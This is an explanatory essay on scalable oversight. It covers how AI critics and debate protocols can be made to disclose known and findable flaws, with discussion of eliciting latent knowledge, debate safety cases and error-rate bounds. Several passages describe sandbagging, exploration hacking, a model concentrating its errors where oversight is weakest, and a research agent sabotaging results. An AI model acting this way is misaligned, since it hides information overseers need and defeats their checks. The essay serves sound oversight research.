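# Getting AI Systems to Disclose Flaws: Those They Know and Those They Could Find

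## Known flaws, findable flaws and disclosure

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how people can judge AI systems when they lack the time or skill to check the systems' work themselves. In most of its methods, an AI system checks a piece of work and reports the flaws to a human. A flaw can be missing from that report either because the checker noticed it and did not disclose it, or because the checker did not look for it but would have found it by looking.

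Software development shows most clearly why people want AI's help finding flaws. Programmers submit changes to a shared codebase as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally inspects before the changes go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output of pull requests with AI. They reached that target after ten months. By then each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. People were inspecting less of the code, but rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, so the study is not evidence that the code got worse. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues,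 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the public code-hosting site GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews of the rest.

Adding an AI reviewer does not by itself solve this. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company. Those who used AI to review code did not report less trouble keeping up with the volume.

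Difficulty is a separate problem from volume. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) reported that contractors OpenAI paid to review code caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than language models did, despite having a median of five years' Python experience and spending around fifty minutes per example. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes did not know the particular software library. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) extend the worry to systems more capable than any human, where a person may not even be able to tell whether the system's justification for its answer is valid.

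### Judges, critics and debates

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that humans follow, with help from AI systems, to judge and reward a model's work. The judge is the human, or a weaker model standing in for the human, who sets the reward by deciding which claims to accept.

An unaided judge rewards whatever looks right, and a model trained hard enough against that judge learns the judge's weaknesses. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared this to the board game Go. A program trained to beat one opponent of fixed strength soon picks up tricks that work on that opponent, but then loses badly to a strong one.

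The simplest help is a critic, a model whose task is to point out flaws in a piece of work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave a model a question and an answer and had it describe a flaw in the answer in plain language. They expected this to work because confirming a bug somebody has pointed out takes less effort than finding it. On a summarisation task, people with a critic's help found about 50% more flaws than people without it.

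McAleese and colleagues trained a critic model to find bugs in code. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into a program that a model had written and recorded what they had done. This bug is a planted flaw, meaning that the tester knows it is there. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, knowing what a good critique ought to mention. A reward model learned to predict those rankings, and the critic was trained to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The finished critic caught more planted bugs than the contractors did. It also reported some bugs that did not exist, but contractors working with the critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

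In a debate, two models argue before a judge and the winner gets the reward. The debaters usually narrow the dispute to one contested sub-claim after another, so the judge has to rule only on the last and smallest. According to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), debate relies on the idea that a debater has reason to tell the truth if it knows that its opponent can catch a lie and refute it convincingly. Debate therefore depends on disclosure as much as critique does. The opponent must know the flaw and point it out, which is impossible when the argument is obfuscated, meaning neither debater can feasibly find its flaw.

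### What reinforcement learning strengthens

Both kinds of helper usually learn by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares attempts at the same question with one another. If the attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the training signal for attempt $i$ is

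$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average. If all the attempts earn the same reward, none is above or below the average, so the group contributes nothing to training.

Suppose a critic would name a certain flaw in one attempt out of a thousand, the reward depends on naming it, and training draws sixteen attempts. The chance that at least one of them names the flaw is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6%. In the other 98% or so of such groups of sixteen, no attempt earns the reward for naming the flaw, so making that reward bigger does not help. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) states the general precondition that a model must produce some successful attempts itself before training can improve it. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*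 (2026), a survey of training methods for large language models, attempts vary mainly because the model picks each next word or word fragment with some randomness. This randomness does not direct the model to check for flaws in places it would otherwise never check.

Training can also narrow what a model tries. In the arithmetic tasks of *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), a trained model no longer started certain valid solution paths, although it could still complete them when given the first step. The tasks did not involve looking for flaws, but a critic that had stopped trying certain kinds of inspection would be hard to distinguish from one that was bad at them.

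### The two requirements

When a model's job is to report the flaws in a piece of work, three sets of flaws matter.

- $K$ is the set of known flaws: those the model already represents internally, whether or not it says so.
- $F(b)$ is the set of findable flaws: those the model would find if it searched in earnest within a search budget $b$, which may be an amount of computation, a length of time or a number of attempts.
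- $R$ is the set of real flaws that the model reports.

The reporting requirement is the demand that the model disclose every known flaw:

$$K \subseteq R.$$

The search requirement is the demand that the model look for findable flaws and disclose what it finds:

$$F(b) \subseteq R.$$

$R$ excludes false alarms, so they need a separate limit. Otherwise a model could meet both requirements by calling every line of a program faulty. This is a practical concern, since McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques, which tend to cover more of the real problems, also contain more invented bugs and trivial complaints.

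An invented example gives the sets some numbers. A tester plants ten flaws in a program and numbers them 1 to 10. After one reading, the model internally represents flaws 1 to 4. Were it to search in earnest with a budget of 50 runs, each a fresh attempt to find something wrong, it would find flaws 1 to 8. Its actual report lists flaws 1, 2 and 3. So

$$K = \{1,2,3,4\}, \quad F(50) = \{1,\dots,8\}, \quad R = \{1,2,3\}.$$

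The reporting requirement fails by one flaw, number 4. The search requirement fails by five, numbers 4 to 8.

If the model adds flaw 4 to its report, it fully meets the reporting requirement, but the human still doesn't learn about six of the ten flaws, four of which the model could have found. A model can meet this requirement even more easily by skimming the program and noticing nothing, since $K$ is then empty and it has nothing to disclose. The search requirement also covers flaws the model could have found, but only within a given budget $b$. The findable set might contain five flaws with a budget of 5 runs and nine with 5,000, so a promise that a model reports "everything it could find" has no definite meaning until someone states $b$.

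In this example every known flaw is also findable, because an earnest search would begin by writing down what the model had already noticed. A model that meets the search requirement therefore also meets the reporting requirement. The tester knows only the ten flaws she planted and the three the model reported, so she has to infer which flaws belong to $K$ and $F(50)$.

### Why the border is not sharp

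The example treats a flaw as either known or not known, which is tidier than what researchers find when they look inside models. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured factual knowledge as a matter of degree. For one question, they take all pairs of a correct answer and a plausible wrong answer, score each answer with some function $S$ computed from the model, and count how often the correct one comes out ahead:

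$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(\text{correct}) > S(\text{wrong})}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

Their $K_q$, which is unrelated to the set $K$ above, is a number between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means the model ranks every pair correctly, and random scoring would give about a half. The value also depends on whether the score comes from the probabilities the model gives to its words or from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Across three small open models, the classifier detected about 40% more knowledge on average than the best outward measure, with gaps ranging from 14% to 57% depending on the model.

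For flaw 4, likewise, the model might rank "this loop stops one step early" above the false alternatives 70% of the time. Whether that counts as knowing the flaw depends on a cut-off that someone has to choose, and the size of $K$ depends on that choice.

Gekhman and colleagues also found that in 9% of their questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. They count this as deeply hidden knowledge. Whether it counts as knowledge for the purposes of disclosure is more doubtful, because the researchers showed the model the true answer before reading its activations, and recognising an answer is different from finding it.

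Factoring illustrates the difference between being able to check an answer and already having it. Anyone told that 83 divides 8,051 can check it in a minute with pencil and paper, but finding that factor without the hint takes longer. For a number with many hundreds of digits, a computer can check a proposed factor almost instantly but may be unable to find one. Its ability to check the factor doesn't mean it already had it. Similarly, a tester who asks "does the loop in line 40 stop one step early?" has given the model the flaw to check. A correct "yes" shows that the model can verify flaw 4, but not whether the flaw was in $K$ before she asked.

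A model may also be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could write valid critiques of them. The model was better at telling them apart on summaries and a kind of logic puzzle, and better at critiques on addition and a reading-comprehension test. The result for summaries suggests that the model had knowledge it did not express in its critiques. But Saunders and colleagues note that it may instead have recognised the writing style of a careless author and guessed that the answer was poor, without noticing any particular flaw. In that case, it would have nothing specific to disclose.

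The border of $F(b)$ is blurred by chance. If one run finds a given flaw with probability $s$, and the runs are independent, then $n$ runs find it at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - s)^n,$$

the formula that Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, use for the problems a model can solve within a sampling budget. With 50 runs, a flaw that turns up in 10% of runs is almost certain to appear. A 2% flaw appears with probability 64%, and a 0.1% flaw with probability 5%. To say that the model "would find" eight flaws is to have settled on some cut-off, for instance an even chance, which for 50 runs corresponds to about 1.4% per run.

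Which model performs better can also depend on how many attempts each gets. On a puzzle that involves counting legs, Wu and colleagues found that a model trained by reinforcement learning solved 28% of questions on the first attempt, compared with 4% for the model it was trained from. With 1,024 attempts per question, the original model solved 40% and the trained one 30%. These experiments did not test critics, but if critics behave the same way, the critic that finds more flaws in one reading could find fewer over many readings.

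### Four explanations of an unreported flaw

A flaw can be missing from the model's report for four reasons. To illustrate all four with the ten-flaw program, suppose the model read the program once, tested only the module containing flaw 9, found nothing there, and stopped.

| Flaw | In $K$ | In $F(50)$ | In $R$ | Why it is missing from the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes | yes | (reported) |
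| 4 | yes | yes | no | known and withheld |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | no | yes | no | findable but not searched for |
| 9 | no | no | no | searched for and missed |
| 10 | no | no | no | beyond the model's reach |

A model can "withhold" a flaw without having a motive. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 working on a maths problem about knitting yarn whose conditions contradicted each other. The model identified the contradiction in its working, repeatedly reconsidered it, then chose a reading and gave an answer that never mentioned the conflict. A user who saw only the answer would not have known that the problem was contradictory. The remedy here is to get the model to report what it has already identified, and more computing time would not help.

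Asking the model to be candid won't reveal flaws 5 to 8, because it can truthfully say it knows of no further problems, so it has to search for them. It might find flaw 9 with a larger search budget. Flaw 10 might depend on how an undocumented piece of hardware behaves. If so, this model can't find it however long it searches, and the overseer needs a different model or an engineer with access to the hardware.

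It is hard to tell from a single report which explanation is right, partly because a model can search honestly and still miss a flaw. As calculated above, a 50-run search has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a flaw that appears in 2% of runs, so the absence of one findable flaw from a report does not show that the model didn't search.

A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability. Sandbagging could explain why a model doesn't mention flaw 4 or doesn't search for flaws 5 to 8, and a half-hearted search could make a findable flaw look like an honest miss. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids certain strategies during training so that they are never reinforced. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that avoids good counterarguments because it does not want humans to know about them. A critic that never searched a certain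 kind of module in training would not develop a habit of searching it, and its neglect of flaws 5 to 8 would look just like the narrowing in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, which nobody has suggested was intentional.

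## Choosing what an oversight protocol must guarantee

The designer of an oversight protocol could require it to meet the reporting requirement or the search requirement, though research on debate usually aims at neither. A designer might instead want the judge to hear about every flaw that an equally able opponent could find, or might only want the judge's final verdict to be correct. These four guarantees differ a lot in how much they take to achieve, and a protocol can meet one while failing the rest.

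### The ten-flaw program under each guarantee

The model in the ten-flaw example knows flaws 1 to 4, would find flaws 1 to 8 in an earnest search of 50 runs, and reports flaws 1 to 3.

Let $O(b)$ be the set of flaws that an equally able opponent would find with search budget $b$. The opponent guarantee requires that the judge hear about all of them, from either model. If the opponent is an identical copy of the first model, $O(50)$ equals $F(50)$ and the guarantee covers the same eight flaws. But "equally able" could also mean a different model that finds just as many flaws overall. If that model would find flaws 1 to 7 and flaw 9, the guarantee covers flaw 9, which the first model would miss, but no longer covers flaw 8.

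To illustrate the verdict guarantee, suppose the judge must decide whether to release the program, and any one of the ten flaws is serious enough to block release. The judge can then correctly reject the program after confirming just one flaw.

| Guarantee | What the judge must hear about | What a report of flaws 1, 2 and 3 leaves out | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting requirement | flaws 1 to 4 | 4 | no |
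| Search requirement, 50 runs | flaws 1 to 8 | 4 to 8 | no |
| Opponent guarantee, 50 runs, different model | flaws 1 to 7 and 9 | 4 to 7 and 9 | no |
| Correct verdict | any one flaw | nothing | yes |

So the verdict is correct even though seven of the ten flaws stay undisclosed. It would still be correct if the model had reported only flaw 1, and the programmer would then repair that flaw and send back a program with the other nine. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes the general point that a correct verdict does not determine which correct claims the debaters present.

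That doesn't make the verdict guarantee the weakest of the four. If a program's only flaw is number 10, which neither model can find, then neither has anything to disclose, and an empty report meets the first three guarantees. The judge releases the program, and the verdict is wrong.

A designer could try to use correct verdicts to get flaws disclosed by changing the question to "does this program contain any flaw that is missing from the list?" The judge can answer correctly as soon as someone names flaw 4. The judge then adds flaw 4 to the list and asks again, and each further correct answer brings out at least one more flaw. Eventually only flaw 10 is missing, and the correct answer is still "yes", but nobody can say why. The protocol therefore cannot guarantee a correct verdict on this question, although it was easy to guarantee one on the original question.

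### Reporting what the model knows

The reporting requirement closely matches a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train a model to report facts that it has worked out but its overseers cannot see.

Their example is an AI system that runs the machinery of an imaginary vault protecting a diamond. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted picture looks good to humans. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine. But the system could predict that picture only because its internal calculation took the tampering into account, so in an ordinary sense it knows about the tampering.

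The obvious remedy is to give the model a second output, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" The training questions have to come from situations simple enough for humans to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The direct translator converts the model's own picture of events into human terms.
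- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

People labelled the training questions correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and training does not favour the translator. If people mislabelled a few cases, training would favour the simulator, because it copies their mistakes. The reporters' answers differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when the overseer most needs the answer. In code review, a human simulator would list only the flaws that a human reviewer would notice. If reviewers tend to overlook flaws like number 4, it would leave flaw 4 out, even if the model had detected it.

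In one attempted fix, which resembles planting flaws, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that only imitates the people watching would get these cases wrong. Christiano and colleagues reply that training could instead produce a reporter that draws the best conclusions available to any human. If a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, this reporter would check for all hundred and score perfectly, but it would still miss an attack that relied on a physical effect no human understands. Planted flaws in programs have the same limit, since testers can only plant the kinds of flaw they can think of.

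Another idea was to penalise complicated reporters, which was meant to count against the simulator because it has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator has to interpret everything inside the predicting model, so it becomes more complicated as that model grows, while the simulator does not. For a large enough model, the penalty would favour the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. The best evidence that a model knows is that it correctly predicts an event's consequences while denying the event. For flaw 4, the loop that stops one step early, a tester could ask what the program will print for a table of 100 rows. If the model predicts 99 rows but says the loop is correct, it has failed. Its silence about flaws 5 to 8 does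 not count as a failure, because it has not worked them out. The problem statement also requires the reporting model to run in about the same time as the original, which leaves little time to search for more flaws.

The main attraction of the reporting requirement is that the model has already done the work, so disclosure should take almost no extra effort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) adds in its 2025 alignment research agenda that honesty is probably necessary for the safety of superintelligent systems, since a deceptive one could hide information that matters for safety.

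This standard is hard to check. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and consider only clear-cut cases, so their standard would not settle whether a model "knows" a flaw that it ranks above the alternatives 70% of the time. They also found counterexamples to every training method they considered. Christiano put the chance that any method could work in the worst case at perhaps 50%. According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an explainer from the AI research group EleutherAI, the most common approach in practice is some variation on asking the model what it thinks.

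Christiano and colleagues argue that debate would not solve this problem, even if it worked as well as its supporters hope. Training can give a model knowledge with less compute than any process of argument and experiment would need to explain it. They compare a model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds that way, and think the second could take much more compute to train. Buhl and colleagues, who favour debate, similarly worry that turning a model's learned rules of thumb into step-by-step arguments might take enormous trees of argument. A model could therefore know about a flaw that no debater could show to exist with a practical amount of compute.

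### Paying for a search, or for an opponent

The overseer pays for the search requirement in computation, and the stated budget understates the bill. If flaws 5 to 8 each turned up in only 1.4% of runs, the even-chance cut-off for 50 runs, and finding one had no bearing on finding another, a fully earnest search would find all four only one time in sixteen. To cut the chance of missing a 1.4% flaw to 5%, the number of runs $n$ has to satisfy

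$$(1 - 0.014)^n \le 0.05,$$

which takes 213 runs. A designer who wants every flaw in $F(50)$ reported reliably has to pay for about four times the nominal budget, or else promise only that each flaw will appear with some stated probability.

Breaches are also hard to detect, because the overseer can only estimate what the model would have found. The opponent guarantee partly addresses this, because the overseer can run an opponent and see what it finds. If the opponent reports a real flaw that the first model left out, the report exposes the omission and informs the judge of the flaw.

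The weakness is that the opponent is usually very similar to the model it opposes. In an online comment about debate, Irving describes both debaters as having the same set of heuristics, which for language models means using the same model or a similar one. If training has taught both to skip the module containing flaws 5 to 8, neither will mention them. The opponent guarantee has then failed, because an earnest opponent would have found all four flaws, but the overseer sees two models agree. An unrelated model is less likely to skip the same module, but someone then has to establish that it is equally able.

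A debater that finds the flaw in its opponent's argument may still lose the debate. According to UK AISI, malicious debaters in earlier OpenAI studies with human participants could win by using ambiguous language. Prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability, has a related limit. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) acknowledges that this protocol cannot accurately judge certain problems even when both debaters know the correct answer.

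### A safety case built on correct answers

Buhl and colleagues make the fullest argument for aiming at correct verdicts. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their scenario, an AI company uses an agent to do AI research and worries that it might sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, runs for perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper.

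They define honesty as giving correct answers, so a model that sincerely reports a mistaken belief is not being honest. If a model correctly answers "reject", it counts as honest on that question even if it does not disclose flaw 4. The argument depends on four claims.

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
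2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not rise past a slightly larger fraction $\varepsilon$.
4. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Evidence for the first claim includes rewards that have stopped improving. But rewards would also level off if a debater were avoiding a winning strategy, so the company also needs exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the model isn't missing out on substantial reward from strategies it hasn't tried. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust exploration guarantees.

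The company can't test the second claim by marking the answers, because it uses debate on questions where it can't check answers itself. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary procedure in which a judge rules on every branch of a tree of all possible arguments and counterarguments. They would need to prove that debate gives nearly the same results as this procedure, and then argue that those results are mostly true. The second step could fail if judges share a bias, or if a debater uses one word in two senses in different parts of an argument and no judge sees both parts.

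The third claim is needed because good behaviour in training may not last. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely when its inputs change or an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt. Buhl and colleagues propose that the company keep training the system throughout deployment, using debates about the work it does there.

They also remark that aiming only for honesty, rather than accuracy, might relax their stability assumption, which is roughly that small errors in the debaters' probabilities do not change the final answer. Honesty here has to mean something closer to its everyday sense, in which a model can be honest but wrong, so a designer who chose this weaker target would have to accept sincere mistakes. That option is hypothetical for now, because this kind of honesty has no formal definition. UK AISI lists finding one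 as an open problem and hopes that it would also reduce the resources debate needs.

Buhl and colleagues themselves call the overall argument "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases in general borrow their name and basic idea from safety-critical industries, but are rarely worked on throughout a system's life and mostly try to justify the system after it has been developed. This objection only partly fits Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which begins by specifying a deployment setting and plans for continued training.

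### What a one per cent error rate allows

The second and third claims bound an average. A system that makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 1% makes 100 errors, and the bound holds no matter which decisions are wrong.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 decisions concern changes to a company's login system. With an average error rate of 1%, about one of those 100 will be wrong if errors fall at random, but all 100 will be wrong if every error falls on the login system. UK AISI makes this point about its own approach, noting that standard learning theory treats failures as random, whereas the worst case for safety is a model that can control where they happen.

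An average bound on the judge's errors has the same weakness. A judge might be wrong about only 1% of the questions that come up naturally, but debaters influence which questions the judge has to answer. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* warns that they could concentrate their questions on the small fraction that people get wrong. Repeating the debate helps less when the judges share a bias. Buhl and colleagues propose debating the agent's final paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate independently, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five in a row, but a false paper that exploits a bias common to all the judges passes all five.

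Buhl and colleagues respond by assuming the worst about every error and choosing a setting that can absorb the damage. In a low-stakes setting, $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake, where $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost and $k$ is the delay before retraining. If the worst decision wastes a day's work and developers retrain after every 50 decisions, at most 50 days' work can go wrong before the next correction. Retraining does not remove the remaining errors, however. Over $T$ decisions, the bound on total losses grows in proportion to

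$$\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T.$$

With $\varepsilon' = 0.01$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the second term equals $100\rho$, the loss from 100 worst-case decisions. A company can tolerate that if $\rho$ is a wasted day.

Sabotage might also require several bad actions together. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run with a 1% error rate, so it makes ten errors on average. If errors are random and sabotage takes 50 bad actions, it almost never happens. If it takes five, about 97% of runs contain enough. Even the 50-action case is only this rare if the errors are spread across runs. A 1% average over 100 runs allows 1,000 errors, enough to make every action in one run a bad one. Buhl and colleagues therefore reset the datacentre between runs and require that the runs cannot coordinate with one another.

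In other settings, even one error is too many. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of a law or contract in which every passage has to be correct. If each of 1,000 passages independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the whole document is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. UK AISI calls failures "concentrated" when relatively few actions are enough for humans to lose control of a misaligned model. Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims do not hold in high-stakes settings. The company cannot rely on correcting the model after an error there, because the first error may already have done the harm.

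Such settings call for a guarantee that holds case by case. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a user accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through. If the bound holds for every false claim, the model can't beat it by choosing where to be wrong. Debate also has theorems of this kind, including one that Holland and colleagues restate from the work on doubly-efficient debate. For every true claim in a certain class, an honest debater has a strategy that wins at least two-thirds of the time, whatever its opponent does. Two-thirds is lower than 99%, but it applies to each claim separately, so a majority vote over 101 independent debates raises it above 99.9%.

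The protocol requires many human judgements. When the debaters dispute a step that depends on what a person would say, the judge settles it by collecting $192d^2 \log 100$ independent answers, where $d$ is 150 times a measure of how sensitive the computation is to small errors. With a sensitivity of 1 and a natural logarithm, settling one step takes about 20 million answers. Nobody could run the protocol as written with human judges, but a practical version might need far fewer answers, because mathematicians seldom try to keep such constants small in proofs.

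## Testing which flaws the model already knows

An overseer needs some estimate of $K$, the set of flaws the model knows about, to tell whether the model meets the reporting requirement. A tester can ask the model openly for flaws, ask it about a particular step, or train a classifier to read its internal activations. None of these methods gives $K$ exactly. Asking openly tends to miss known flaws, while an estimate based on questions about particular steps tends to include flaws that the model did not know until the tester asked.

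### An open request for flaws

The tester gives the model the work and asks what is wrong with it, without hinting at where to look. If the model describes a real flaw in specific terms, it knew about the flaw by the time it answered. An omission is harder to interpret, because the model may have known about the flaw and not reported it, or may never have noticed it.

The wording of a prompt affects how many flaws a model discloses. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) tested models on faulty questions with three prompts: one simply asked for an answer, one also invited the model to say what prevented a valid answer, and one asked directly whether something was wrong. Models recognised many more of the faults when the prompt raised the possibility that a question was faulty. The paper examined 646 cases in which GPT-4 called a question faulty when asked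 directly but did not object while answering it.

Newer models often mention the flaw, but not always where a tester would look. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid version and a version made impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down, and its left end has to lift off. The impossible version includes a gauge reading of downward movement at that end. Every reply had to give a status of "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn that a problem might be impossible.

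Three recent Anthropic models correctly turned down 78 of the 90 impossible problems. They marked the other 12 as solved, but AI raters judged that the models also pointed out the flaw in all 12 replies, and in 11 of them the models then solved a corrected version of the problem. A tester who read only the status would have wrongly left all 12 flaws out of $K$. Eight of the 12 came from the beam problems, where ignoring the odd gauge reading is a natural fix, so the pattern may be less common elsewhere.

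An older model, Sonnet 5, failed differently. On 14 of the 30 impossible problems, it ran a check that exposed the contradiction but then drew the wrong conclusion from the result. Those flaws belong with flaw 9, as ones the model searched for and missed.

One round of open requests is not enough to test which flaws a model already knows. Opus 5 turned down 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in another run about a day later. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its answers vary that much between runs.

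### A direct question about one step

Next, the tester asks about one place in the work, for instance whether the loop in line 40 stops one step early. A yes shows only that the model recognises flaw 4 when somebody points to it. The model may have learned of the flaw from the question itself, as it would if the tester asked about flaw 5, which the model had not noticed.

Yang and Wang found signs that asking about flaws can prompt a model to look for them, even when the request doesn't point to a step. They replaced the form's "cannot solve" status with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 4.8 then turned down all 30 impossible problems, up from 9. In an earlier run, it had mentioned the flaw in only 8 of the 23 impossible problems it failed to turn down, so Yang and Wang suggest that the new form may have prompted the model to check as well as to report. If rewording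 a form can prompt checking, a question that names a line of code probably does so more strongly.

Questions can also lead a model to report flaws that aren't there. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked language models to look for errors in physics solutions written as numbered steps. For 50 sound solutions, they told seven of the models that a wrong answer was known to be correct. The models then flagged these solutions 58 percentage points more often than when given the right answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning.

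A tester can check whether the model invents flaws by also asking about sound steps. That control does not help with flaw 5, because the model has found a real flaw and is right to say yes. Asking for an immediate answer, without working, gives the model less opportunity to start searching for flaws once asked, but it may also hide knowledge that the model needs a few lines to express.

Some flaws aren't in any single step. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found a locatable false equation in only 32.9% of the failed mathematical solutions it studied. In the rest, every stated equation was true. One solution multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem didn't call for, but all its arithmetic was correct. A tester who asked about each equation in turn would be told, truthfully, that it was correct. Testers therefore also need to ask about the solution's plan or its interpretation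 of the problem.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose the tester asks the same question about 20 flawed steps and 20 sound ones, in random order, and the model flags 14 of the flawed steps and 6 of the sound ones. The sound steps have no flaws to recognise, so the tester treats those six flags as guesses and sets the guess rate at $g = 6/20 = 0.3$. Let $k$ be the share of the flawed steps that the model really recognises. It flags all of these, and also flags 30% of the remaining $1-k$ by guessing. Since it flagged 70% of the flawed steps altogether,

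$$0.7 = k + (1-k)\times 0.3,$$

which gives $k = 0.4/0.7$, or about 0.57. The model recognises about 11 of the 20 flaws, and about three of its 14 correct flags were luck. For a hit rate $h$, the general formula is

$$k = \frac{h-g}{1-g}.$$

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied a model that gave wrong answers to maths problems it could solve. Later in the conversation, the model admitted to 77% of its wrong solutions, but it also said that 40% of its correct solutions were wrong, so the 77% probably overstates how many of its errors it knew about. With $g = 0.4$, the correction lowers the figure to about 62%.

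In Yang and Wang's study, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b turned down 10 of the 30 impossible problems but also 14 of the 30 valid ones, so the correction puts $k$ below zero. Its stated reason was always the difficulty of computing by hand.

With only 20 steps of each kind, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.16, so the model might recognise anywhere from about 5 to 17 of the 20 flaws. The formula also assumes that the model flags unrecognised flaws as often as it flags sound steps. Suppose instead that it can tell that 10 of the sound steps are fine, and flags 6 of the other 10 because it is unsure. Its guess rate when unsure is then 0.6. If it flags unrecognised flaws at that rate, $k$ drops to 0.25, or 5 of the 20 flaws.

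A stricter control is to pair each flawed item with a correct version and count a success only when the model judges both correctly. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) did this with pairs of medical notes that differed by one sentence. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the pairs right. Of the 15 models tested, none larger than 70 billion parameters, 13 did worse than that because they tended to give both notes in a pair the same verdict.

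These models had looked moderately good on the usual score, F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. But a model that flags every note in a balanced set gets an F1 of two-thirds without getting a single pair right. When models flagged both notes in a pair, they usually cited the right sentence in the erroneous one, so even citing the right sentence is weak evidence that a model recognises the flaw.

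Recognition still gives only an upper bound on prior knowledge, because the 11 recognised flaws may include several that the model noticed only when the tester pointed at them. Even this bound holds only if the model answers candidly, since a sandbagging model could say no when asked about a flaw it knows. Misleading context can also lower the count. Yeadon and colleagues collected 177 cases in which a model had located the first error exactly. When they then falsely told the models that the solution's wrong answer was correct, the models judged 98 of these solutions free of errors.

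### Telling that work is bad and saying why

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between telling that an answer is bad and naming the flaw. They took two answers that a model had written to the same question and chose between them in two ways:

- As a discriminator, the model gave the probability that each answer contained a flaw, and they kept the one with the lower probability.
- As a critic, the model wrote a critique of each answer. People judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and they kept the answer with the less serious flaw.

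The gap is the average quality of the answers the first method keeps minus the average quality of those the second keeps. With only two answers to choose from, even a perfect chooser's pick would beat a fresh answer from the same model just 75% of the time, so the range for seeing a difference is fairly narrow.

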